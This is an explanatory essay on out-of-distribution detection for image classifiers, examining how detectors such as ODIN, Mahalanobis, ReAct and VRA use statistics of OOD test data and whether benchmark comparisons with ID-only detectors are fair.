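# Whether out-of-distribution detectors that use statistics of the unseen data can be compared fairly with detectors that do not

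## How post-hoc detectors are scored and where information about unseen data can enter

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to any picture, even one that shows something else, and often with high confidence. In medicine, this could be a picture of a disease that was missing from the training set. An OOD detector scores how familiar each input looks, so that the system can pass unfamiliar ones to a person instead of guessing. Researchers call data from the classifier's training distribution and classes in-distribution (ID) data, and anything else OOD data.

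Post-hoc detectors don't change the trained classifier and compute their score from values it already produces. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the field, compares twenty of them in one results table. Some detectors need only in-distribution data. Others use out-of-distribution (OOD) data to choose the form of the score, set its constants or fit its weights, and sometimes this data comes from the same datasets used for testing. Whether a ranking that mixes the two kinds is informative depends on how the scores work and what the OOD data add to them.

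### From logits to a familiarity score

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. An image x passes through the network until the last layer but one produces a vector of several hundred numbers, the penultimate-layer features. A final layer turns these into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, f_1(x) to f_K(x), with K = 10 here, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

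p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

The standard baseline uses the classifier's largest class probability as the familiarity score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, although they did not much trust the probabilities. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. But ID images tend to get an even higher maximum probability, so the ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are misleading.

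Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the maximum with a quantity they call the energy. In its simplest form, the familiarity score is the negative energy:

−E(x) = log Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. The softmax score therefore discards the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that this level carries information, because the largest logit tends to be higher on ID data. They compare a CIFAR-10 image with an image from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The maximum softmax scores are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores (negative energies) are 11.19 and 7.11.

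Both scores are usually counted as ID-only detectors, meaning that their form and constants depend only on ID data. Other post-hoc detectors use the features from one layer earlier. Some measure how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class. Others use feature shaping, which means they alter the features, for instance by clipping large values, and then compute the energy or a similar score from the result.

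### Borrowed datasets and two measures

No one can sample from everything a classifier does not know, so researchers use other image collections as OOD data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR classifiers on photographs of scenes and on synthetic noise, and later researchers have continued to do this. The usual ID sets today are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. For a CIFAR classifier, the OOD images may be digits, textures, scenes or the other CIFAR dataset. For an ImageNet classifier, they may come from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. Benchmarks classify OOD sets as near-OOD if they are hard to tell from the ID data and far-OOD if they are easy to tell from it, based on semantic similarity or measured difficulty.

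"OOD" in a results table refers to a handful of named datasets, and each one differs from the ID data in ways that have little to do with novelty. Zhang and colleagues left out two popular datasets because resizing had left obvious artifacts in their images, which made detection trivial.

Two measures dominate. For a score S that is higher on more familiar inputs, the AUROC is the probability that a random ID input outranks a random OOD input, with ties counted as half:

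AUROC = P(S(x_in) > S(x_out)) + ½ P(S(x_in) = S(x_out))

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is taken from a single point on that curve. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Setting this threshold requires only ID data. Both metrics depend only on how a score ranks inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have the same FPR95.

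FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Liu and colleagues' energy score had a much lower FPR95 than the softmax score (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, while Liu and colleagues use ID inputs. This choice doesn't affect AUROC if the score's sign is flipped to match, but it can change FPR95, because the 95% applies to whichever inputs are treated as positive.

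### Why statistics of the OOD data are worth having

If an input's probability density under the ID data, p_in(x), and its density under the OOD data, p_out(x), are both known, the best possible score is the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all rules that wrongly reject at most a given share of ID inputs, a threshold on the density ratio accepts the fewest OOD inputs. This holds for every share, so no other score has an ROC curve that rises above the ratio's at any point, as *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states for ranking problems generally. No other score can therefore have a better AUROC or FPR95. By the same argument, if p_in and p_out are the densities of one activation's value, their ratio is the best score that uses only that activation.

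Nobody has p_out for natural images, but samples go a long way. Suppose a designer trains a binary classifier to separate ID images from OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal output is

p_in(x)π / (p_in(x)π + p_out(x)(1 − π))

where π is the share of ID images in the mixture. This expression rises with the density ratio and so gives the same ranking. A histogram of OOD activations is a cruder estimate of the same thing. The optimality has a condition attached, which is that the OOD data in the fit and the OOD data in the test come from the same distribution.

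A one-dimensional example shows how much that condition matters. Each input is a single number z, with ID data drawn from the normal distribution N(0,1), which has mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data drawn from N(3,1). The logarithm of the density ratio is 4.5 − 3z, so the best score ranks lower z as more familiar. A random OOD value minus a random ID value has mean 3 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability 0.983. This probability is the AUROC, and no detector can beat it on this set. A detector built from the test set's own density is called an oracle detector, and researchers report its results to show the best achievable performance.

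A second OOD set is drawn from N(−3,1). The fitted score nearly always ranks these inputs as more familiar than the ID data, giving an AUROC of 0.017. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts practically all of these OOD inputs.

A designer who had never seen either set might have used −|z|, which treats values far from zero in either direction as unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.967 on both sets. (An OOD value is larger in absolute value than an ID value when their sum and their difference have the same sign, which has probability 0.983² + 0.017².) So knowledge of the first set raised AUROC by 1.6 points there and lowered it by 95 points on the second set. The gain on the first set looks bigger in FPR95, which is 8.8% with that knowledge and 14.9% without it, a difference large enough to change a detector's rank in a results table.

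However, the example makes −|z| look better than it is. Ranking by −|z| is the same as ranking by p_in, or by a density ratio in which p_out is constant, and Zhang and Wischik point out that this fails when the OOD data lie where the ID density is highest. If the OOD data come from a narrow distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for instance, the AUROC of −|z| drops to about 0.06.

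### Routes of OOD access

OOD access means any use of OOD data, or of statistics computed from it, to design, tune, fit or run a detector. It can happen at five places, and the data used can be related to the test data in different ways.

Information about unseen data is least visible when it enters through the form of the scoring rule. A designer plots activations for ID and OOD images, notices where they differ, and writes a function that exploits the difference. In the most explicit version, the designer computes an activation function from histograms of OOD data. The OOD images can be the test samples or others from the same dataset. Information can also enter without anyone fitting anything, when a field keeps the ideas that do well on the datasets it always tests on. Zhang and colleagues suspect something like this when they note that progress on near-OOD data has been slower, perhaps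 in part because earlier work designed and evaluated its methods mainly on far-OOD datasets. By this standard, even the energy score may not be perfectly ID-only, though the influence of OOD data on it would be very hard to measure.

Information about unseen data is easier to trace when it enters through a detector's constants. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which has two constants, a temperature that divides the logits and the size of a small perturbation to the image. For each OOD dataset, Liang, Li and Srikant held out 1,000 random images, picked the constants that gave the lowest FPR95 on them, and scored the detector on the remaining images. A detector is target tuned when, as here, its tuning and test images come from the same dataset. A validation-tuned detector gets its constants from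 one OOD set that the benchmark reserves for tuning. OpenOOD reserves such a set and requires that its categories not overlap with those of the test images. In each OpenOOD benchmark, the tuning images share a source dataset with only one of the test sets.

A fit can also produce weights or densities, which can hold far more information than two constants. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe detectors that use several layers of the network and learn one weight per layer by regression on ID and OOD images, so they have a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset. Other researchers fit a model that combines several existing scores. Researchers usually test the fit on held-out images, which again come from the same dataset. If the fitting data come entirely from a dataset other than the target, the arrangement is a held-out dataset protocol.

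Some methods train the classifier itself on OOD images, so they are not post-hoc, but they are compared with post-hoc detectors on the same test sets. Liu and colleagues' second method fine-tunes the network to give ID images low energy and outlier images high energy. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that appears in CIFAR. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 33.01% for the plain energy score to 3.32%. Although the training outliers come from a separate dataset, a collection that large may well cover much of what the test sets contain. Zhang and Wischik believe that such similarity or overlap is why real outliers work better than artificially altered ID images.

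The last place this information can enter is the running system, where some detectors adjust themselves as unlabelled test samples arrive, ID and OOD mixed together. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to distinguish post-hoc from test-time methods. Both work on a trained classifier, but test-time methods also use the test samples to improve detection. A deployed system does receive such a stream, so using it is legitimate. It is harder to justify using 1,000 labelled images from a dataset that is supposed to be unknown.

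### Two senses of "fair"

Complaints about unfair comparison in this field run together two different worries.

One requirement for a fair comparison is that all detectors have equal information. If ODIN gets two constants chosen separately for every test set and the maximum softmax score gets no tuning, the gap between their results reflects both the quality of ODIN's method and the value of the extra data. A benchmark organiser could correct this by giving the OOD data to every detector or to none. But if every detector gets enough samples of the target set, the best possible score is the density ratio between in-distribution and OOD data, which a binary classifier can estimate. The benchmark then measures only how well each detector estimates that ratio.

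The other worry is whether a published score roughly predicts how a detector will perform in use, where OOD inputs come from sources that nobody chose in advance. Holding out images from the same dataset does not test this. As Lee and Kang note, that check rules out memorisation of individual images but not a fit to features that identify the dataset. In the one-dimensional example, fresh samples from N(3,1) would keep confirming the figure of 0.983, however many were drawn.

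Whether two detectors have equal information is a separate question from whether their scores are valid for unseen data. Two detectors given the same samples from N(3,1) compete on equal terms, but both scores are misleading as estimates of performance on N(−3,1). If an ID-only detector and one tuned on dataset A are both scored on dataset B, they have unequal information, but each score is a valid result on a source that neither was built around. Whether the inequality matters then depends partly on whether the person installing the detector could also obtain dataset A.

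Zhang and colleagues call training or tuning on test OOD data an erroneous practice, mostly because it leads to overoptimistic results. Domain generalisation, the study of models that must work on data sources absent from their training, already has a rule for such cases. Researchers in that field call any choice that uses data from the test domain "oracle selection" and ask that results obtained this way carry a disclaimer. According to Lee and Kang, OOD detection has not adopted this rule.

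## ODIN, Mahalanobis and the first tests on a third dataset

ODIN (2017) and the Mahalanobis detector (2018) made it normal to tune a detector separately for every OOD dataset in a results table. Other researchers soon objected, and by 2019 they had published a benchmark that tunes detectors on one OOD dataset and tests them on another, and a detector with no constants to tune.

### ODIN and its two constants

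ODIN starts from the maximum softmax probability and changes the calculation in two places. It divides the logits by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax score. ODIN then shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises that score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

The familiarity score is S(x̃; T), computed from the shifted image.

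Liang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to explain why a high temperature helps. At high T, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the rest, which tends to be larger for ID images. At lower T, the score also depends on the average squared gap, which makes detection harder. Among images with the same average gap, ID images tend to have more uneven logits. For a photograph of a dog, for example, the logit for "cat" is close behind and the one for "truck" is far below. This unevenness increases the average squared gap, which lowers the score.

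The pixel shift raises log S by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. This sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, so ID scores rise more. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The point at which this happens depends on both the ID and the OOD images, and the OOD images are supposed to be unknown.

Liang and colleagues tuned the constants for each OOD dataset by searching 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004. This cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for DenseNet, a common network design, when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped images from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, the best T was 1000 for every set of natural images, but the best ε varied. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it was 0.0014 on six of the seven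 OOD sets and 0 on the other, a set of crops from the scene collection LSUN. With CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038.

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset, tested it on others, and concluded that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven datasets had led to the same constants, so switching among those six changed nothing. Tuning on the seventh, the LSUN crops, roughly doubled FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet images, from 7.5% with ODIN tuned on the target dataset to 14.9%. That was still well below the softmax baseline's 40.7%. The appendix covers only CIFAR-10 classifiers, not CIFAR-100 classifiers, for which the best ε varied more.

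Two of the seven datasets also had a defect. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reports that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images distributed with ODIN's code have a black frame two pixels wide. Without the frame, ODIN's AUROC for a CIFAR-100 DenseNet fell from 94.5% to 88.5% on the TinyImageNet crops and from 94.7% to 87.9% on the LSUN crops. The softmax baseline lost about four points on each, so much of the drop was not due to tuning. Held-out images from these datasets have the same frame, so testing on them could not have exposed the problem.

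### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked with the network's features instead of its softmax output. Write φ(x) for the penultimate-layer features of an image. Their detector computes the mean μ_c of these features over the training images of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

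M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance makes this a Mahalanobis distance, in which a deviation counts more in directions where the training features vary little. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, M(x) increases with the density of the nearest class.

Everything up to this point comes from ID training data. OOD images enter with two additions. One is a pixel shift like ODIN's, this time in the direction that raises M(x), with ε chosen from 11 values. The other repeats the distance calculation at several layers ℓ of the network and adds up the results:

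score(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

The weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression that separates ID images from images of the OOD dataset on which the detector will be tested. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and chose ε on the same images.

For a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer alone had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%. This version, fitted only to ID data, beat the softmax baseline (89.9% and 67.5%) but did clearly worse than ODIN, which was tuned on SVHN (96.7% and 13.5%). The full detector, which adds more layers and a pixel shift and was also tuned on SVHN, reached 99.1% and 3.6%. These figures don't isolate the value of the SVHN images, though, because the extra layers and the pixel shift might help even with constants from another source.

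Lee and colleagues tried one such source, adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM shifts every pixel of an ID image by a small amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, which often makes the classifier wrong. They used these images in place of the OOD images, both to fit the weights and to choose ε. The table gives AUROC for ResNet classifiers under the two kinds of tuning.

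| ID data | OOD data | ODIN, tuned on OOD data | ODIN, tuned on FGSM images | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD data | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.0 | 93.9 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 87.6 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
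| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that their Mahalanobis detector maintains its performance without OOD data. It nearly does on CIFAR-10, and with DenseNet on CIFAR-100 against LSUN it lost only 0.1 points. But with ResNet on CIFAR-100 it lost between 10 and 16 points, and on the SVHN pair its FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. They also wrote that the adversarially tuned version beats even an ODIN tuned on OOD data, but the same table has exceptions, such as 84.4% against ODIN's 93.9%. Techapanurak and colleagues add that FGSM has its own constant, the size of the shift, and that Lee and colleagues never discuss how to choose it.

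### Constants that change with the data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, later compared these detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using 34-layer ResNets and the same training procedure throughout. In one round they allowed no OOD data for tuning. They fixed ODIN at T = 1000 and ε = 0, which switches off the pixel shift, and used only the penultimate layer for the Mahalanobis detector because, they explain, the layer weights "cannot be properly chosen" without OOD examples. In the other round they tried 44 combinations of T and ε for each pair and kept the best.

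The best combination of T and ε varied a lot. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and TinyImageNet as OOD data, it was T = 1 and ε = 0.001. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the classifier on only 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, it was T = 10 and ε = 0.01. With SVHN as the OOD data, the same cut in training data changed it from T = 10 and ε = 0 to T = 100 and ε = 0.05. A temperature of 1000, which had seemed a safe default in the original ODIN experiments, was best for only two of the 16 pairs with full training data. So an ε that works well for one classifier may not suit a retrained one, even if the OOD data stay the same.

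Tuning also changed the rankings. Tajwar and colleagues tested their own detector, POD, which uses no OOD data. It averages the squared distance between an input's features and those of 20 stored training images per class. With full training data, POD looked clearly better than untuned ODIN, which beat it on only 4 of 16 pairs, but about equal to tuned ODIN, which beat it on 8. With 10% of the training data, ODIN beat POD on 13 pairs without tuning and on all 16 with tuning.

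No detector was best in every case in either round, and Tajwar and colleagues built two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show why. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. The softmax score is highest on the OOD points and has an AUROC of 0%, while a nearest-neighbour distance gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the class boundary and near some stray ID points, and the softmax score gets 100% against 32.5% for the distance. They conclude that the usual problem setting is too broad for any one method to be best. If that is right, OOD samples are valuable mainly because the designer can use them to find out which of these situations to prepare for.

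### OD-test

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) proposed OD-test, which measures how well a detector works when the OOD data it is tested on differs from the OOD data used to tune it. The test uses three datasets. The method first trains on images from a source dataset, which defines what counts as ID. It then uses held-out source images and OOD examples from a single fitting dataset to set its constants and its threshold for rejecting an input. Shafaei and colleagues then measure its accuracy on source test images and images from a third, held-out dataset, which the method has never seen. Both groups have equal weight, so random guessing scores 50%. They repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

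The sources were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10, whose photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's and mostly show the same kinds of object. These sets also served as OOD data, along with NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces) and two kinds of random noise. The methods included the softmax baseline, ODIN, nearest-neighbour distances, reconstruction error from an autoencoder, two ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and a density model called PixelCNN++. The Mahalanobis detector was not among them. Counting variants, Shafaei and colleagues tested 34 detectors on 308 combinations each. They also ran 22 of these detectors under the older, target-tuned scheme, which allows 46 pairs.

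Accuracy dropped the most for a plain binary classifier trained to separate the source from the second dataset. It was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%. If it still accepted nearly all the source images, as seems likely, it caught only about 36% of the OOD images. Shafaei and colleagues report that, in general, accuracy is most overestimated for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the second dataset.

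ODIN, with its two constants and a threshold, did better, and was the best method on the larger and more varied images. But its average accuracy there was below 80%, and Shafaei and colleagues judged none of the methods ready for use on such images. On simple images like MNIST's, nearest-neighbour distances in pixel space did as well as any other method. PixelCNN++ sometimes did worse than guessing.

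OD-test compares methods fairly on information, because every method gets the same second dataset. It is weaker as an estimate of performance on unseen data. The average counts a test on random noise as heavily as a test on photographs of unfamiliar objects, and nobody knows how often a deployed classifier would meet each. The 308 combinations also draw on only nine sources of OOD images, so the narrow error bars don't show how well a method would do on a tenth. Shafaei and colleagues say that the second and third datasets should ideally have nothing in common, but OD-test cycles through every choice, so it sometimes tunes on one kind of noise and tests on the other. The more such pairs the collection contains, the smaller the average loss will look.

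Accuracy is also difficult to interpret here because it depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. A score can rank the third dataset perfectly and still have low accuracy if the threshold chosen on the second dataset is wrong for the third. Later work avoids this by holding out whole datasets and measuring the loss in AUROC. The OpenOOD benchmark reserves a fixed tuning set for each ID dataset instead of averaging over all of them.

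### Detectors with nothing to tune

Techapanurak and colleagues took OD-test as the reason to build a detector without constants. They replace the network's last layer. An ordinary last layer has a weight vector w_i for each class and computes the logit from its inner product with the features. Theirs uses only the angle between the two:

cos θ_i = w_i · φ(x) / (‖w_i‖ ‖φ(x)‖)

During training the network multiplies these cosines by a scale s(x), which it also predicts from the features, and applies the usual softmax and loss. At test time the familiarity score is the largest cosine. Computing it takes one pass through the network and requires no pixel shift or per-layer weights.

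They evaluated this scaled-cosine detector in two ways. In the conventional test, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector could be tuned on samples of the target dataset. In the second test, modelled on OD-test but measured by AUROC, both had to be tuned on a different OOD dataset. The table gives AUROC on four OOD sets for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Food-101 contains food photographs, and the LSUN crops are the version without the black frame.

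| OOD data | Softmax baseline | ODIN, target tuned | ODIN, tuned on other sets (mean) | Mahalanobis, target tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned on other sets (mean) | Scaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, resized | 76.7 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 97.8 | 88.3 | 95.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 79.2 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 94.9 |
| SVHN | 79.8 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Food-101 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 80.5 | 92.5 |

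(The caption for the second test describes its rows as tuning datasets. But the baseline and scaled-cosine values in each row match those for conventional tests on that dataset, so the rows must be the tested datasets.)

On resized TinyImageNet and SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector beats the scaled cosine when tuned on the target data, but is about ten points behind when tuned on other data. On Food-101, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector both fall below the softmax baseline, which needs no tuning. Results also varied widely around the averages. For the Mahalanobis detector on SVHN, the standard deviation was 16.7 points, because some tuning sets worked well and others were disastrous. The tuning sets included noise and MNIST, which few people would choose for a classifier of colour photographs, so a sensible choice would probably lose fewer points than the average.

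Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, arrived at nearly the same network by different reasoning. Suppose that an unfamiliar image has a probability of 0.1 of being ID, and a probability of 0.09 of being both ID and a cat. A classifier's output is conditional on the image being ID, so it gives the probability of a cat as 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which is high even though the image is probably not ID. Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a quotient, f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x), where g(x) lies between 0 and 1, and use the largest h_i(x) as the familiarity score. They hope that g(x) will behave like the probability of being ID. Without OOD images in training, nothing enforces this, and they say that the structure encourages it but doesn't guarantee it. In the version they recommend, h_i is the cosine of the angle between features and class weights. Dividing this cosine by g(x)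 has much the same effect as multiplying it by Techapanurak and colleagues' scale.

They kept ODIN's pixel shift but found a way to set ε from ID data. Their rule tries six values and takes the one that gives held-out ID images the highest total score:

ε* = argmax_ε Σ_{x in ID validation data} S(x̃)

The reasoning is that the shift helps ID images more than OOD images, so a shift that helps ID images a lot should also separate the two groups. This produces one ε for all OOD datasets.

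Hsu and colleagues compared their detector with the target-tuned results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on six dataset pairs, all with DenseNet. Their detector had the best AUROC on five. On the sixth, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it had 95.9% and the Mahalanobis detector had 97.2%. They also ran ID-only versions of the other two detectors on that pair, using their own rule for ε and equal weights for all layers. ODIN's AUROC dropped from 93.8% to 85.6%, and the Mahalanobis detector's dropped from 97.2% to 89.9%.

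Hsu and colleagues copied the target-tuned figures from Lee and colleagues' paper, so the comparison calls for some caution. For ODIN on CIFAR-100 against resized TinyImageNet, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 85.2%, while Liang and colleagues had reported 90.7% for the same pair and network design. Hsu and colleagues' ID-only ODIN got 91.1%, so it looks about six points better than target tuning by Lee and colleagues' figure, but about equal to it by Liang and colleagues' figure.

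These wins over tuned detectors show that a detector can do very well on the standard datasets without OOD access. They don't show how much OOD access helps, because both new detectors retrain the classifier with a different last layer and so are not post-hoc. The retrained classifiers are also less accurate on CIFAR-100, where Techapanurak and colleagues' Wide ResNet fell from 81.0% to 78.5% and Hsu and colleagues' DenseNet from 77.0% to 75.9%. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping the standard network for classification and running the new one beside it, which avoids the loss but means training and running two networks.

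The advantage also depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the training images. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, which also has sketches and other drawings. On sketches of other kinds of object, their detector had an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 81.8% for the softmax baseline. On photographs of other kinds of object, where only the class is new, their detector had 69.8% and the baseline 75.1%. The ID-only Mahalanobis detector was close to chance on these photographs, at 53.6%. New classes in a familiar style are arguably what most users want an OOD detector to catch.

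Even these two detectors use some OOD information. Techapanurak and colleagues chose the details of their last layer by comparing AUROC on resized TinyImageNet, one of their test sets. Leaving that layer out of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), for example, raised AUROC there from 91.3% to 95.8% with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Hsu and colleagues recommend the cosine version of their detector because it was the most robust of three versions in experiments averaged over the same eight OOD datasets as their main results.

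## The VRA activation function computed from histograms of OOD data

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector take a few constants and weights from OOD data, but a histogram of OOD activations can supply the entire shape of the scoring rule. In 2023, Xu, Lian and colleagues extended ReAct, an earlier feature-shaping method, in *VRA* (variational rectified activation). They worked out the best way to alter a classifier's activations before scoring, and their formula contains the density of the OOD data. They tested one version that only imitates the formula's general shape, one that estimates the density from 1% of the data, and one that uses all of the data.

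### ReAct

ReAct replaces every penultimate-layer activation z with min(z, c) and then computes the energy score as usual. Sun, Guo and Li, in *ReAct*, introduced it in 2021 after comparing the activations of a ResNet-50 on ID and OOD images. On ImageNet images, all units had similar average activations. On iNaturalist images, a few units had much higher averages than the rest, and such units can produce large logits for an unfamiliar image. Clipping therefore takes more away from OOD images than from ID images. It reduced FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.7% to 20.4%, and the average over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures from 58.4% to 31.4%. (SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes, and Textures contains patterned surfaces and objects.)

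The limit c is the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun and colleagues picked this percentile from seven candidates by testing on images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is drawn at random from a normal distribution. The choice of percentile affects the error rate. The 90th was also the best of the seven on the four test sets, where the 80th had an average FPR95 of 41.5%. Because the percentile was chosen using noise, ReAct is not target tuned.

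The test sets did influence the form of the clipping rule. Sun and colleagues plotted average activations for all four, found the same skew towards high values in each, and based both the rule and its mathematical justification on this skew. They also checked that Gaussian noise produces a similar pattern. Noise may therefore have worked well as a tuning set partly because it shares the skew that clipping exploits.

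Sun and colleagues also built an oracle detector for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activation using a mean and variance recorded during training. For OOD images, they replaced these with the mean and variance of a batch of OOD images. The average AUROC was 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct and 86.2% for the plain energy score. Using this detector requires knowing which images are OOD before scoring them, an assumption Sun and colleagues call impractical. They report the results in a separate table.

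### Deriving the optimal activation function

Xu and colleagues asked whether clipping is the best possible change. They looked for a function g that widens the gap between the average ID activation and the average OOD activation, while changing ID activations as little as possible. The best g minimises

L(g) = E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

where E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD data, and the constant λ > 0 sets how much the gap counts. With p_in and p_out as the densities of an activation's value, this becomes

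L(g) = ∫ [(g(z) − z)² p_in(z) − 2λ g(z)(p_in(z) − p_out(z))] dz

The value of g at one z has no effect on the integrand anywhere else, so each value can be chosen separately. Setting the derivative with respect to g(z) to zero gives

2(g(z) − z) p_in(z) − 2λ(p_in(z) − p_out(z)) = 0

and therefore, wherever p_in(z) > 0,

g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

Take λ = 1. Where an activation value is equally common in ID and OOD data, g* leaves it alone. Where it is twice as common in OOD data, g* lowers it by 1, and where it is half as common, g* raises it by 0.5. Substituting g* back into the gap shows that the gap grows by λ E_in[(1 − p_out/p_in)²], which is positive unless the two densities are the same. (Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound of half this amount.)

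The correction that g* adds to each activation is closely related to the density ratio, which gives the best possible ranking. If activations were independent, the best score would be the sum of log(p_in/p_out) over all of them. When the two densities are similar, this logarithm is approximately 1 − p_out/p_in, so the correction is roughly what the activation would contribute to the best score. The final layer then multiplies the corrected activations by its class weights, so the final score matches the best score less closely.

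ID data alone can't determine g*. If a function h never exceeds λ and averages zero over the ID data, then p_in(z)(1 − h(z)/λ) is never negative and integrates to 1. It is therefore a possible OOD density, and the optimal function for that density is z + h(z). So almost any correction is optimal for some OOD data, and a designer without OOD samples has to assume something about the OOD data. Assuming that p_out equals p_in gives g*(z) = z, which is the plain energy score. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) drops the OOD term from a similar objective, which is also an assumption.

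### OOD information in the shape of VRA

To see what g* looks like in practice, Xu and colleagues made histograms of a ResNet-50's activations on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and computed g* for each OOD dataset. All three functions lower both very low and very high activations and raise those in between. ReAct lowers only the high ones. VRA imitates both reductions with three pieces:

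- VRA(z) = 0 if z < α
- VRA(z) = z if α ≤ z ≤ β
- VRA(z) = β if z > β

The thresholds α and β are percentiles of the ID activations, for example the 60th and 95th for CIFAR. The variant VRA+ adds a constant γ to the middle piece.

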